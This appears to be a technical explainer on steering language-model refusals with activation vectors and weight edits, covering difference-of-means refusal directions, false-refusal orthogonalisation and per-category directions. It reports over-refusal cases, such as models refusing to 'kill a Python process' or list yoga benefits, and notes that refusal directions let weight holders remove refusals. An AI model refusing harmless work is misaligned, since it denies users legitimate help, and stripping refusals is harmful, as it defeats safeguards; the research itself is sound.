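# Adjusting what language models refuse with activation steering and weight arithmetic

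## Refusal boundaries and the places where they can be adjusted

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of customers with different needs. A game studio wants a language model to write a scene in which one character threatens another with a weapon. A publisher of children's books for Arab and Islamic countries wants no alcohol in its stories, so friends who go out for a drink should have coffee or juice. Both customers could easily be renting the same model, but the default version suits neither, because it may refuse to write the threat scene and nothing in it keeps alcohol out of the children's stories.

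The developer could retrain the model for each customer, but few customers would justify the cost. Two cheaper techniques change a model after training. Activation steering adds a vector to the numbers the model computes as it runs, and weight arithmetic adds the difference between two sets of weights to the model's stored weights.

### What refusal training does

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further, on example answers and graded attempts, to help with most requests and decline some. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual version of this second stage, in which the model is trained to comply fully with safe prompts and refuse unsafe ones. The model generalises from its examples to form a boundary between the requests it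 answers and the ones it refuses, so developers don't set that boundary directly.

The policy behind the training usually divides disallowed content into harm categories, such as crime, hate or unqualified medical advice. OpenAI writes a separate specification of safe and unsafe output for each category. There is no standard list of categories. Zhang and colleagues use seven named categories and a remainder, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas. A finding about "one category" therefore depends partly on how the study divides the content.

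The boundary can fail in two directions. One is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. The stock example is asking how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reproduces an answer in which Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused to help harm any living being, "including a Python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to surface resemblance, because training a model to refuse more toxic prompts also tends to make it refuse more harmless prompts that look like them.

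A model can also make the opposite error, complying with a harmful request. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that ask for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one phrased as an engineering calculation and refused the one that sounded more like a plan.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. They found practically no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Those two results fit a trade-off in which more cautious models over-refuse more and comply with less harm. But the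 Indian model Airavata did badly on both measures (40.70% and 11.70%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%). Models evidently differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in how cautious they are.

The boundary also varies by topic. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a benchmark about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people.

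Most of the models in that audit are small and several generations old, and current models separate the two kinds of request far better. But a model with one fixed boundary still can't suit both the studio and the publisher, however good its judgement. The threat scene is acceptable to the studio, while the publisher's policy forbids violence apart from general mentions of historical battles. Refusing the scene is therefore over-refusal at the studio, and writing it is harmful compliance at the publisher.

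OpenAI has softened the refusal boundary with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5. The training still aims at a single policy, but it rewards the model for being as useful as it can within that policy, so a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses may get a general answer instead of a refusal.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

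x ← x + (attention update)

x ← x + (feed-forward update)

The running vector x is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it carries information from one layer to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. It then selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the billions of numbers in the matrices that compute these updates. They stay fixed once training ends, so every request uses the same ones. Activations are the intermediate results, including the residual stream, and each request produces its own. A forward pass is a single run from tokens to probabilities. Training repeatedly runs a forward pass, works backwards from the error to find how each weight contributed to it, and changes all the weights slightly. Fine-tuning applies the same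 process to a finished model with new data.

### Four places to move the boundary

The prompt is the easiest place to adjust refusals. The business that deploys a model, usually called the operator, can put instructions in a system prompt that precedes the user's messages. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets operators loosen some defaults this way, such as those on depicting violence in fiction, and restrict others, within limits that Anthropic sets. OpenAI also combines a small set of rules that nobody can override with a larger set of defaults.

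A system prompt can substantially change how a model handles harmful requests. Without one, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless test prompts, and 94.67% of its answers to harmful requests gave no help with the harm. With the near-final system prompt of the claude.ai website, it refused 0.34% of the harmless prompts, and the share of safe answers to harmful requests rose to 99.53%. Failures on harmful requests therefore fell by about nine tenths with only a very small rise in wrong refusals, which is a demanding standard for any method that works inside the model. System prompts were less dependable in *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio input. *AOR-Bench* compared prompts that stressed helpfulness with ones that stressed scrutiny. The scrutiny prompt raised refusal in some models, but in others it made little difference or lowered refusal in certain categories.

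The second place is the activations. During generation, the software that runs the model adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one or more layers:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A larger α steers more strongly, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. A common way to compute v, used in *Steer2Edit* (2026), is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other. If one set contains harmful prompts and the other contains harmless prompts, the result is a refusal direction. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can change α between requests or stop using the vector, but it requires software that can intervene in the forward pass.

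Editing the weights avoids that requirement. If θ stands for all the weights of the model and τ for a set of changes to them, the edited model is

θ′ = θ + ατ

and it runs like any other model. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, give this as a main reason to prefer weight edits, since systems built to serve models quickly expect a standard forward pass. The price is that the edit applies to every request until someone changes the weights back.

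The last place where refusal boundaries can be adjusted is earlier training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model once on many different written policies, so that it learns to follow whichever policy is in its system prompt. A new customer then needs only a new written policy, without further training. To the operator this looks like ordinary prompting, but it relies on the earlier fine-tuning.

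A customer who reaches a model only through its developer's interface can adjust refusals only by changing the prompt. The other three places require access to the weights, which means either using an open-weight model or getting the developer's cooperation.

### Three meanings of "training-free"

Researchers use the label "training-free" for methods with quite different costs.

Steering with a vector needs only forward passes and never changes the model's weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates each of its refusal directions from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that do not. Someone still has to collect the prompts and choose a layer and a steering strength α, usually by trying several.

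A classical task vector is training-free in a weaker sense. It is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the model it started from:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Somebody must therefore fine-tune a copy of the model first. Once τ exists, changing the setting only requires choosing α and adding ατ to the weights, so *WAQS* (2026) lists this technique under training-free weight editing. Perin and colleagues count it as a method that requires fine-tuning, because each new behaviour needs its own fine-tuned copy. The two classifications differ only in whether they count the initial fine-tuning. An operator who wants separate controls for ten harm categories would need ten fine-tuning runs, but could then try any number of settings with little extra computation.

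Some newer weight edits don't need a fine-tuned copy of the model. *Steer2Edit* and the method of Perin and colleagues both start with a steering vector, computed from forward passes, and use matrix arithmetic to convert it into a change to the weights. The resulting edit is lasting, like a task vector, but takes roughly as much compute as a steering vector. Only experiments can show whether it also behaves like a task vector.

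### Selectivity and category specificity

An adjustment to refusal can be precise in two senses. Selectivity is how well the adjustment separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Category specificity is how little an adjustment for one harm category changes refusal in the others.

Suppose the game studio finds that its model refuses too few requests involving religious hatred, and wants to increase those refusals without changing refusals about violence. An engineer measures the share of requests the model refuses before and after applying some method. The figures are invented.

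| Category | Requests the stock policy disallows | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 60% → 95% | 4% → 4% |
| Violence | 60% → 95% | 4% → 4% |

The rows show high selectivity, since the model refuses far more of what the stock policy disallows and no more harmless requests. But the columns show that the method failed, because refusal of violent content rose by 35 points when nobody wanted it to, and the model now refuses the studio's fight scenes. Averaging the two categories together, as many evaluations do, would have made the method look like a complete success.

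Conversely, a method can be specific to its category but poorly selective within it. For example, it might raise refusal of hateful requests to 95% and leave refusal of violent requests unchanged, but also start refusing 40% of harmless questions about religion.

Poor specificity probably matters more when an operator lowers refusal. A studio that uses an unspecific method to make a model refuse fewer violent requests also makes it refuse fewer hateful ones, and the studio may not notice because its writers rarely ask for hateful content.

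Joad and colleagues derived directions from 11 sets of prompts, covering hate speech, crime, unqualified advice and several kinds of request that models decline for reasons other than safety. Steering along any of these directions raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together.

### How refusals are counted

Two rates recur in this research. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or adversarially worded, that get a harmful answer. Al Hasan and Biswas measure a similar quantity, which they call harmful compliance, and Anthropic's harmless response rate is its complement. Both rates depend heavily on the prompts. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those on XSTest, another benchmark built to provoke over-refusal.

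When there are thousands of answers, a program generally also has to decide which ones are refusals. The simplest kind searches for stock phrases. This could work tolerably for older models such as GPT-4o. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals without explanation from that model, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so phrase matching can miss their refusals.

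Researchers therefore mostly use a second language model as the judge, though its instructions differ between studies. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to decide whether a refusal was unwarranted. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer to a refusal that rules out even safe related topics. Al Hasan and Biswas use three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

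Two judges from different developers also labeled the same answers. Their over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.990), but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356, so the over-refusal figures deserve more trust. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's harmful-compliance rate was ten times the other's (1.12% against 0.11%). Most of the disagreement concerned answers that mixed a disclaimer with some help. Small differences in attack success between two steering methods may therefore reflect the choice of judge as much as the methods.

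The number of refusals is also a poor measure of harm. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the judge marked answers from Anthropic's models as engagement when they redirected a dangerous request to support services and gave no harmful help. Anthropic's own graders saw the opposite case, in which Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. They scored the answer as a failure because of the procedural detail.

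How to interpret a refusal rate also depends on the make-up of the test set. Joad and colleagues use 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refuses half of each. Refusal and over-refusal therefore both start at 50%, which makes movement in either direction easy to see. An over-refusal rate of 20% would be a large improvement on that test but a serious failure on Anthropic's harmless prompts.

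## How a refusal direction is found and applied

Researchers find most refusal directions by subtracting one average activation from another, a calculation called difference of means. Most later work on refusal follows the version in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

### From prompts to a vector

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They ran each model on all 256 and read the residual stream at a fixed layer and a fixed token position. If μ stands for the mean activation of a group, the vector is

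r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as being short instructions in English. Differences between individual prompts mostly average out. The resulting vector, r, reflects any systematic difference between the groups, including accidental ones. If the harmful prompts happened to be longer, r would partly encode length.

The length of r, written ‖r‖, is the distance between the two means. Dividing by it gives a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction:

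r̂ = r / ‖r‖

This unit vector then takes the place of v in the steering formula:

x′ = x + αr̂

Arditi and colleagues add the refusal direction at a single layer, for every token. One layer is enough because the residual stream carries the added direction to all later layers.

### A worked example

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts have the mean activation (3, 1, 2) and the harmless prompts (1, 1, 0). The difference is

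r = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2)

Its length is √(2² + 0² + 2²) = 2.83, so the unit direction is r̂ = (0.707, 0, 0.707). The middle number is zero because the two groups have the same average there.

Now a new request arrives with the activation (1, 2, 1). Its projection on r̂, meaning how far it extends in that direction, is

1 × 0.707 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.707 = 1.41

The harmless mean has a projection of 0.71 and the harmful mean 3.54, so this request lies nearer the harmless group. Setting α = 2 changes the activation to (2.41, 2, 2.41), leaving the middle number unchanged, and raises its projection to 3.41, close to the harmful mean.

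Suppose also that this toy model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 2.12, the midpoint between the two means. It then answers the request before steering and refuses it afterwards. But adding αr̂ raises the projection of every request by α, whether or not the request is harmful. Steering with α = 2 therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 2.12 to 0.12, and the model refuses even the average harmless request. Steering doesn't change the order of the requests along r̂, so no value of α can make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

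Real models are more complicated than this example because their later layers process the shifted activation nonlinearly. Still, the example probably explains much of why Joad and colleagues saw refusal and over-refusal rise together.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Chat software wraps each user message in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after the message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Arditi and colleagues read activations at these tokens, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

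Generating and judging full answers for every candidate would be slow, so the researchers use a shortcut. Each model tends to open its refusals in a few standard ways. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, generally starts with "I". If P is the total probability the model gives to such openings as its first token, then

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

Computing the score takes one forward pass, and a score of zero means an even chance of a refusal. The researchers compare candidate vectors on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts that they did not use to compute the means. They look for a vector that changes refusal strongly and changes little else. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) set a threshold for the second condition. They discard any vector that shifts the first-token probabilities by more than 0.2 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much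 two distributions differ.

The chosen layer differs between models, so an engineer has to repeat the search for each new one. Joad and colleagues used layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B, layer 16 for Llama-3-8B and layer 14 for Qwen-7B.

### Choosing the steering strength

Joad and colleagues tried a short list of values for the steering strength α, such as 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60. They chose the smallest that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a set limit. They settled on 2.5 for Llama-3-8B and 100 for Gemma-2-9B. Both values multiply a vector of length 1, so the gap presumably reflects much larger activations in Gemma. α is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations, which is why *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports strength as a fraction of the typical activation size at the layer.

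Other researchers look for the largest α that keeps the model's output mostly coherent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses the highest strength that keeps incoherence at or below 10%. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at 15 for each validation example, lowers α by one until the output stops repeating itself, and then averages the resulting values. These rules suit experiments that need a visible effect, but they are a poor fit for refusal because a model can refuse harmless requests in fluent sentences, which a coherence check would miss.

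Text breaks down when α is large enough. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains the extreme case. A transformer normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size, before each part uses it. The updates from later layers therefore stay bounded, while the added vector grows with α and eventually outweighs everything else. The toy activation (1, 2, 1), rescaled to length 1, is (0.41, 0.82, 0.41). After steering with α = 200, it rescales to (0.71, 0.01, 0.71), which is almost exactly r̂. The activation for any other request would end up nearly the same, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

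When the steering strength α is large enough, a handful of tokens take most of the probability. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards "joy" at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". As α rises from zero, most tokens related to the target first become more likely, then less likely as those few begin to dominate. The best α is below the level at which a few tokens dominate, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

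They also derived that, near α = 0, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the added error. Tests on eleven language models matched this pattern, though none of the twelve concepts steered was refusal. They advise finding the largest α before the text clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a fixed loss of quality. For refusal, that loss would have to include over-refusal.

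The theory predicts that the target concept keeps growing with the steering strength α. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) instead found that most personality traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. This is probably compatible with the theory, since a judge can't recognise a trait in incoherent text, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw similar departures from the prediction when punctuation became the most likely token.

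At intermediate strengths, the prompt still affects the output, so the damage needs a different explanation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering pushes activations outside the range that occurs in training, so later layers receive inputs they were not trained to handle. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its model of declining quality on the same idea, assuming that such a range exists but not that it has a particular shape. The explanation is plausible, but both papers treat it as a hypothesis.

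Part of the trouble may lie in the vector itself. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a model's output responds to small changes in a steering vector along different directions. In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes caused large, erratic swings. The component of a difference-of-means vector along these directions made up only 1–5% of its squared length, but steering with that component alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Subtracting it barely changed the vector's direction (the cosine with the original was above 0.974, where 1 means the same direction), and the new vector did better than the original in all 25 tests on longer generated text.

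The calculation takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor, so the correction is quick to try. The figures for wrong-way steering should be treated with some caution, because Azizi and colleagues measured it by the probability of particular first tokens. For refusal the target token was "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

### The single-direction finding and its revisions

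"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a single direction controlled refusal in each. Adding this direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. People with access to a model's weights can also use the direction to remove its refusals.

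Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof. They didn't claim to have found the best direction or to know what it represented, and said it might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They warned that the finding might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for further directions that control refusal independently, meaning that intervening on one barely changes how the model represents the others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they report finding several, though each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect. Refusal therefore has more than one mechanism, and the difference of means finds one direction that controls it effectively. Joad and colleagues add that directions from different kinds of refusal differ geometrically but have much the same effect on how often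 a model refuses.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* examined which parts of four open-weight models produce the refusal direction. Between 28% and 48% of the upstream attention and feed-forward parts were enough to reproduce 88–101% of the steering effect. The attention parts supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content, while some feed-forward parts counteracted it. Adding a vector from outside bypasses these parts and supplies the refusal direction directly, regardless of the request's content.

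### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents that a request is harmful or that the model will refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that a model represents the two separately, at different token positions.

One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later. At each position, the researchers located two clusters, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered still lay near the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay near the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, requests instead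 clustered by whether the model refused or answered them. A model can thus represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things.

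The researchers therefore devised a test in which judging a request harmful and using the language of refusal lead to opposite answers. They gave the model a request and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as a reply. When the request was to make a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

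A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work quite shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. Their second example supports this explanation. When asked whether a request to make a bomb was harmful, the unsteered model correctly answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". A direction that promotes words like "no" and "sorry" would cause this change, while a direction that represented harm shouldn't make the model deny that the request is harmful.

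Over-refusal can have two causes. If the model represents a request as harmless but refuses anyway, the fault lies in the later refusal step, and weakening refusal there could fix it. If it wrongly represents the request as harmful, weakening refusal only hides the error. The game studio's threat scene is a different case, because the model may correctly represent it as violent while the studio's policy allows it. In all three cases, applying a refusal direction changes how readily the model refuses but leaves its assessment of the request mostly unchanged.

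Zhao and colleagues also used the earlier representation to detect harmful requests, classifying each request by the cluster it fell into at the end of the instruction. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, this classifier was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. The classifier was also good at identifying harmless requests that the model had refused.

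Some attacks seem to work by suppressing the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both signals before the answer begins, and it fine-tunes models to link the two. Linking them should make refusal more robust, but it might also make refusal harder to adjust separately.

### Transfer to other languages

Researchers usually compute refusal directions from English prompts, but a deployed model may receive requests in many languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Without steering, the models' refusal rates varied by language. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the 572 harmful test prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

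In Gemma-2-9B, adding a direction computed from English prompts reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, and directions from German and Thai worked about as well. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel, which explains why each worked in the others. The English direction was less effective in Yoruba, where it reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%, perhaps because the model had learned little refusal behaviour in Yoruba for the direction to strengthen.

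These figures cover only harmful prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more outside English. On their measure of separation, where higher is better, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German. An α that works well in English could therefore cause more over-refusal in German, so an operator should test it on harmless prompts in each language before relying on it.

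### Dependence on the model's persona

The effect of a refusal direction also depends on the model's persona. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona and tested it on 313 harmful prompts. The model's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the answers complied, and 56.2% were degenerate. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

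The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. The cosine between them was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. When Zhong and Li cancelled the persona component at one late layer of Llama, refusal returned to 96.8%, while cancelling a random direction made no difference. They conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, and that the persona determines in the late layers whether this affects the answer.

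They also tried restoring refusal by adding the refusal direction. Adding it at an earlier layer, where they had already confirmed that it made the model refuse harmless requests, left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at a late layer raised the rate to 42.8%, and at two late layers to 65.5%. A layer and strength chosen under one persona may therefore fail under another. Operators often give models a character through the system prompt, so it would be sensible to validate α with that prompt in place. However, Zhong and Li changed the persona by steering and tested only two fairly small models, so it is still unclear how much an ordinary character prompt matters.

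### Removing false refusals and keeping true ones

Changing α raises or lowers refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. To reduce only mistaken refusals, an engineer needs a direction associated with them and not with justified refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues construct one by comparing three sets of prompts. The third set contains pseudo-harmful requests, which are harmless but sound dangerous, like the question about killing a Python process.

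The true-refusal vector r is the difference of means from before. The false-refusal vector w uses the pseudo-harmful prompts in place of the harmful ones:

w = μ(pseudo-harmful) − μ(harmless)

The two overlap, because a pseudo-harmful request resembles a harmful one and the model refuses both. Weakening w directly would therefore weaken justified refusals as well. Orthogonalisation removes the overlap by subtracting from w its projection on the true-refusal direction:

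w′ = w − (r̂ · w) r̂

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the pseudo-harmful mean is (2, 3, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean (1, 1, 0) gives w = (1, 2, 1). Its projection on r̂ is 1.41, and subtracting 1.41 × r̂ = (1, 0, 1) from w gives w′ = (0, 2, 0). Moving an activation along w′ changes only the middle number. Because w′ is perpendicular to r̂, the activation's projection on the true-refusal direction stays the same.

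Wang, Hu and colleagues then suppress w′ in the model's activations. Their results for Llama-2-7B show how much the subtraction matters:

| Llama-2-7B | Complies with harmful prompts | Complies with pseudo-harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Suppressing w | 46.1% | 100% |
| Suppressing w′ | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Suppressing w eliminated over-refusal on this test but also made the model answer nearly half of the harmful prompts. With w′, the model answered more than four times as many pseudo-harmful prompts as before and lost very little safety.

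The pseudo-harmful prompts in the table come from OR-Bench, which also supplied the prompts for computing w. On a hard selection from XSTest, which was not used to build the vector, compliance rose from 13.6% to 42.4%. The other models improved less. Llama-3-8B's compliance rose from 27.3% to 47.6% on the OR-Bench prompts, and from 3.1% to 6.1% on harmful prompts. Making the two directions perpendicular at one layer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful prompts as often as before, since later layers can mix the directions again.

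An operator can also subtract only part of the overlap:

w′ = w − λ(r̂ · w) r̂

Setting λ = 1 applies the full method, and λ = 0 leaves w unchanged. In the toy example, λ = 0.5 gives (0.5, 2, 0.5), which still overlaps somewhat with true refusal. Lower values make the model more willing to answer ambiguous requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish, but they also raise the risk that it answers requests it should refuse.

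This gives the operator a second control alongside α, one that can make refusals more selective as well as shift the threshold. How well it works depends on whether the pseudo-harmful prompts resemble those the model wrongly refuses in use, and whether the harmful prompts cover what it should still refuse. Testing with ordinary harmful prompts may not be enough, since Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that models steered this way became more vulnerable to adversarially worded requests.

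## Whether each type of harm has its own refusal direction

The refusal directions in the previous section came from prompts covering many kinds of harm, and steering with them raised refusal broadly. The game studio that wants more refusals of religious hatred but no change for violence needs a narrower direction. The natural candidate is a difference of means computed from hateful prompts alone.

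Researchers have computed separate vectors for different kinds of refusal, and these vectors point in different directions. The dispute is over what an operator gains from that. Steering with a vector computed only from hateful prompts can still make a model refuse to write fight scenes.

### Eleven directions compared

Joad and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. Six sets concern safety or content policy: hate speech, crime, potentially inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice and two general safety sets. Four more contain requests that a model should decline for other reasons. Some would make sense only if the model were a person with a body and a past, some need abilities it lacks (such as transcribing a recording), and the rest are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last set comes from XSTest, the over-refusal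 benchmark.

Every set except XSTest uses the same harmless prompts for the second average, so the differences between their directions come from the prompts that call for a refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were close to perpendicular, such as XSTest and incomplete requests at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain differences this large, because directions computed from fresh samples of a single category had an average cosine of about 0.98.

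An operator, however, mostly cares about the harm categories, and those are much closer together than the typical figure suggests:

| Cosine in Gemma-2-9B | Hate | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |

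The refusal directions for hate and crime are only about 24 degrees apart. Most of the spread in the full comparison comes from the differences between harmful and unanswerable requests. Grouping the directions by similarity also puts safety and content policy in one cluster and missing abilities or information in another.

This is probably because these directions track the grounds for refusing more than the subject of the request. Joad and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to compute a direction, so that each kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety produced smaller shifts (from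 26 to between 30 and 33), and two other rewrites had no effect. The evidence is partial, but it fits the table, since a model refuses hate and crime on much the same grounds even though the subjects differ.

### Steering along each direction

In the main experiment, Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B along each of the 11 directions and tested the steered models on their balanced set of 200 prompts. At the strengths they selected, the four harm directions made Gemma refuse every prompt, harmful or not. In Llama and Qwen, the same directions produced refusal and over-refusal rates of at least 97%. The directions for unanswerable requests usually had nearly as strong an effect, but the one for incomplete requests was clearly weaker in Llama and Qwen.

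A test in which the model refuses everything can't reveal much about differences between directions, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. These are some of the figures for Gemma:

| Direction | α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Unqualified advice | 30 | 98% | 82% |
| Treating the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
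| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |

The 11 directions seem to offer roughly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but at different values of α. At α = 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across the directions. Doubling α for the direction about treating the model as human brings it to almost exactly the point that the hate and crime directions had already reached. An operator who switched from one direction to another would have to choose a new α, but would then get much the same trade-off.

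At α = 10, over-refusal is 20–29% for every direction, well below the unsteered model's rate, which is 50% by design. This is odd, because steering towards refusal shouldn't make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. The figures can probably still be used to compare directions, but not to estimate how much a small α increases over-refusal.

The experiment also measures only selectivity. It tested every direction on the same 200 prompts and pooled the refusal rates across harm categories. If the hate direction at a low α raised refusal of hateful requests before it affected requests about crime, the pooled rate wouldn't show it. At high α, the model refuses everything, so its refusals aren't specific to any category.

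### A shared core of features

To explain why such different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The directions d are called features, and nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any given activation. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B contain 16,384 features, and about 91 are active at a time at layer 20. Researchers use the method because a single feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a request for malware, while a single number in the residual stream usually doesn't.

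For each of the 11 sets, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered, then compared the top 1,000 from each set. At layer 20, the hate and crime lists shared 951 features, and even the least similar pair shared 767. The paper also reports that all 11 lists share 893 features, which is impossible because every pair would then share at least 893. Only 91 features are active at once, so the lower ranks of a 1,000-feature list probably include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers.

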